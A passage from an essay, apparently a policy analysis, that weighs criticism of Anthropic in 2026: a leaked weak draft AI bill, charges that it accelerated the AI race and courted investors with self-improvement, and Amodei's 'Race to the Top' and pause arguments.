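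Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and might make it legally harder to keep a dangerous model off the market than it already was. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft turned proposals the company had been making publicly for months into legislative text. He said it didn't include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas about pacing were so new. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes this explanation and says it misses the central problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic promised to revise the draft.

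This draft is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's argument than anything else in the company's record. Fear of a reckless rival explains why a company won't stop alone, but that reason disappears if a law binds the rival too. A company that sincerely wanted to slow down should welcome a strong law more than almost any other firm would. The remaining explanation is a political judgment that Congress might pass a modest bill but would reject a strict one.

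Amodei has since given that explanation. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a Chinese news report, translates the reply he gave a critic on December 7. He said Anthropic had sought the strictest rules that were politically realistic, and that both opponents of regulation and safety advocates had attacked it for this. He admitted that the company should not have made the draft look like a finished bill and that the draft's clause overriding state laws was too broad. He promised to support mandatory testing, outside evaluators inside the labs and a waiting period before new models help build their successors, with federal rules serving mainly as a minimum that states could exceed.

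Congress will soon test this promise. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027 and have called for AI legislation, though the White House may resist. If stricter bills become realistic and Anthropic still lobbies for weak ones, the political explanation will no longer work.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

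In 2025, critics argued that the people who now lead Anthropic had accelerated AI twice, first by rapidly building larger GPT models at OpenAI and then by founding a competitor that also tried to have the most capable models. The critics said that each step lost the world so much time that nothing these leaders did afterwards could make up for it, and that the leaders' safety research had produced no breakthrough large enough to justify the acceleration. One critic acknowledged writing a deliberately one-sided case.

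Critics also questioned Anthropic's assurances. In 2023 the company wrote that it did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities, and that in 2022 it had kept its first Claude model for safety research when it could have released it. It later released models that led the field. Critics also said the trust it had set up to keep the company to its mission was weak and open to influence from investors. They objected that Anthropic had put secret clauses against criticizing the company in severance agreements, and had stopped using them only after the scandal over similar agreements at OpenAI.

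Amodei's main answer is a strategy he calls a "Race to the Top", which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains. He says many people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few people have done so. He concedes that the strategy works better for a leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field". He thinks Anthropic's record supports the strategy overall, and says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission.

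Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences others. GovAI notes that safety policies of the kind Anthropic pioneered became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Anthropic also committed to embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside a lab with much the same access as employees. A White House accord later recommended similar steps for the whole industry.

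But companies also follow one another in loosening restrictions. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Amodei's account also leaves out what the other companies would have done without Anthropic. They might have built large models almost as soon as they did, or a year or two later, and nobody can test which.

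### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, by a broad group of critics. It accuses Anthropic of racing to build the self-improving AI it warns about, while using its reputation for safety to court investors, employees and the public, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports the Center's three specific charges: that Anthropic presents self-improvement to investors as an advantage, that it dropped its promise to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

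The last two charges are largely accurate, though Anthropic disputes what they imply about its intentions. The Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026) gives evidence for the first. A leaked 2023 presentation to investors described an algorithm for "AI self-teaching". Anthropic also warned in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of AI dramatically accelerating progress.

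The signers include Nobel laureates, leading mathematicians, moral philosophers, AI safety researchers and people who want AI to develop as fast as possible. Many of the academics have no obvious financial interest in the outcome, which makes their agreement useful, but most have never seen inside a lab. Some of the better-informed signers have founded other AI companies. People who want a pause and people who want no regulation can sign the same condemnation of Anthropic without agreeing on what it should do instead.

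Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center, said the signers recognized the danger of "a company that convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". Bandura would have called such reasoning moral justification. Amodei addresses the charge of racing in his second essay, published twelve days later. He writes that the "Race to the Top" does not mean building safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI. He also rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

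Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, calls the essay a step in the right direction but disagrees about the pause. His group thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. It therefore argues that the United States should pause as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate an international deal. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it could without losing.

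Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a narrower demand in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res 2026). He isn't certain whether it can be right to build a deadly technology because one expects to do it more safely, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to try to change the circumstances that make it seem necessary. He complains that when a television interviewer asked Amodei in September whether AI could kill all humans, Amodei changed the subject. This is a good standard for the labs because it starts from their own description of the race. Amodei's two essays partly meet it, but the October draft fell well short.

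### A mistaken strategy or a rationalization?

A lab could build powerful models, earn money from them and publish safety research whether its argument was sincere or an excuse. Its choices are more informative when the argument and its commercial interest favor different actions.

Anthropic's refusal to give way to the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons was such a choice, and a costly one. It shows that the company will lose business over some principles, though not that it would give up its place in the race. Anthropic also acted against its interest when it showed METR damaging evidence. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) gives a similarly mixed assessment, crediting the company with good acts at substantial cost and calling other acts deeply disappointing.

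The draft bill is the strongest evidence against the labs, partly because it was confidential. Unlike Philip Morris, Anthropic was frank about the danger in public, but it asked for weaker rules in private. Its later corrections are welcome, but they came after a leak, so they are better evidence that criticism works than of what the company would have done without it.

A company's safety researchers may sincerely believe the argument while its investors care mainly about revenue, and the company's conduct will depend on who prevails when they disagree. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. He would make that promise much easier to check by saying what evidence would convince him.
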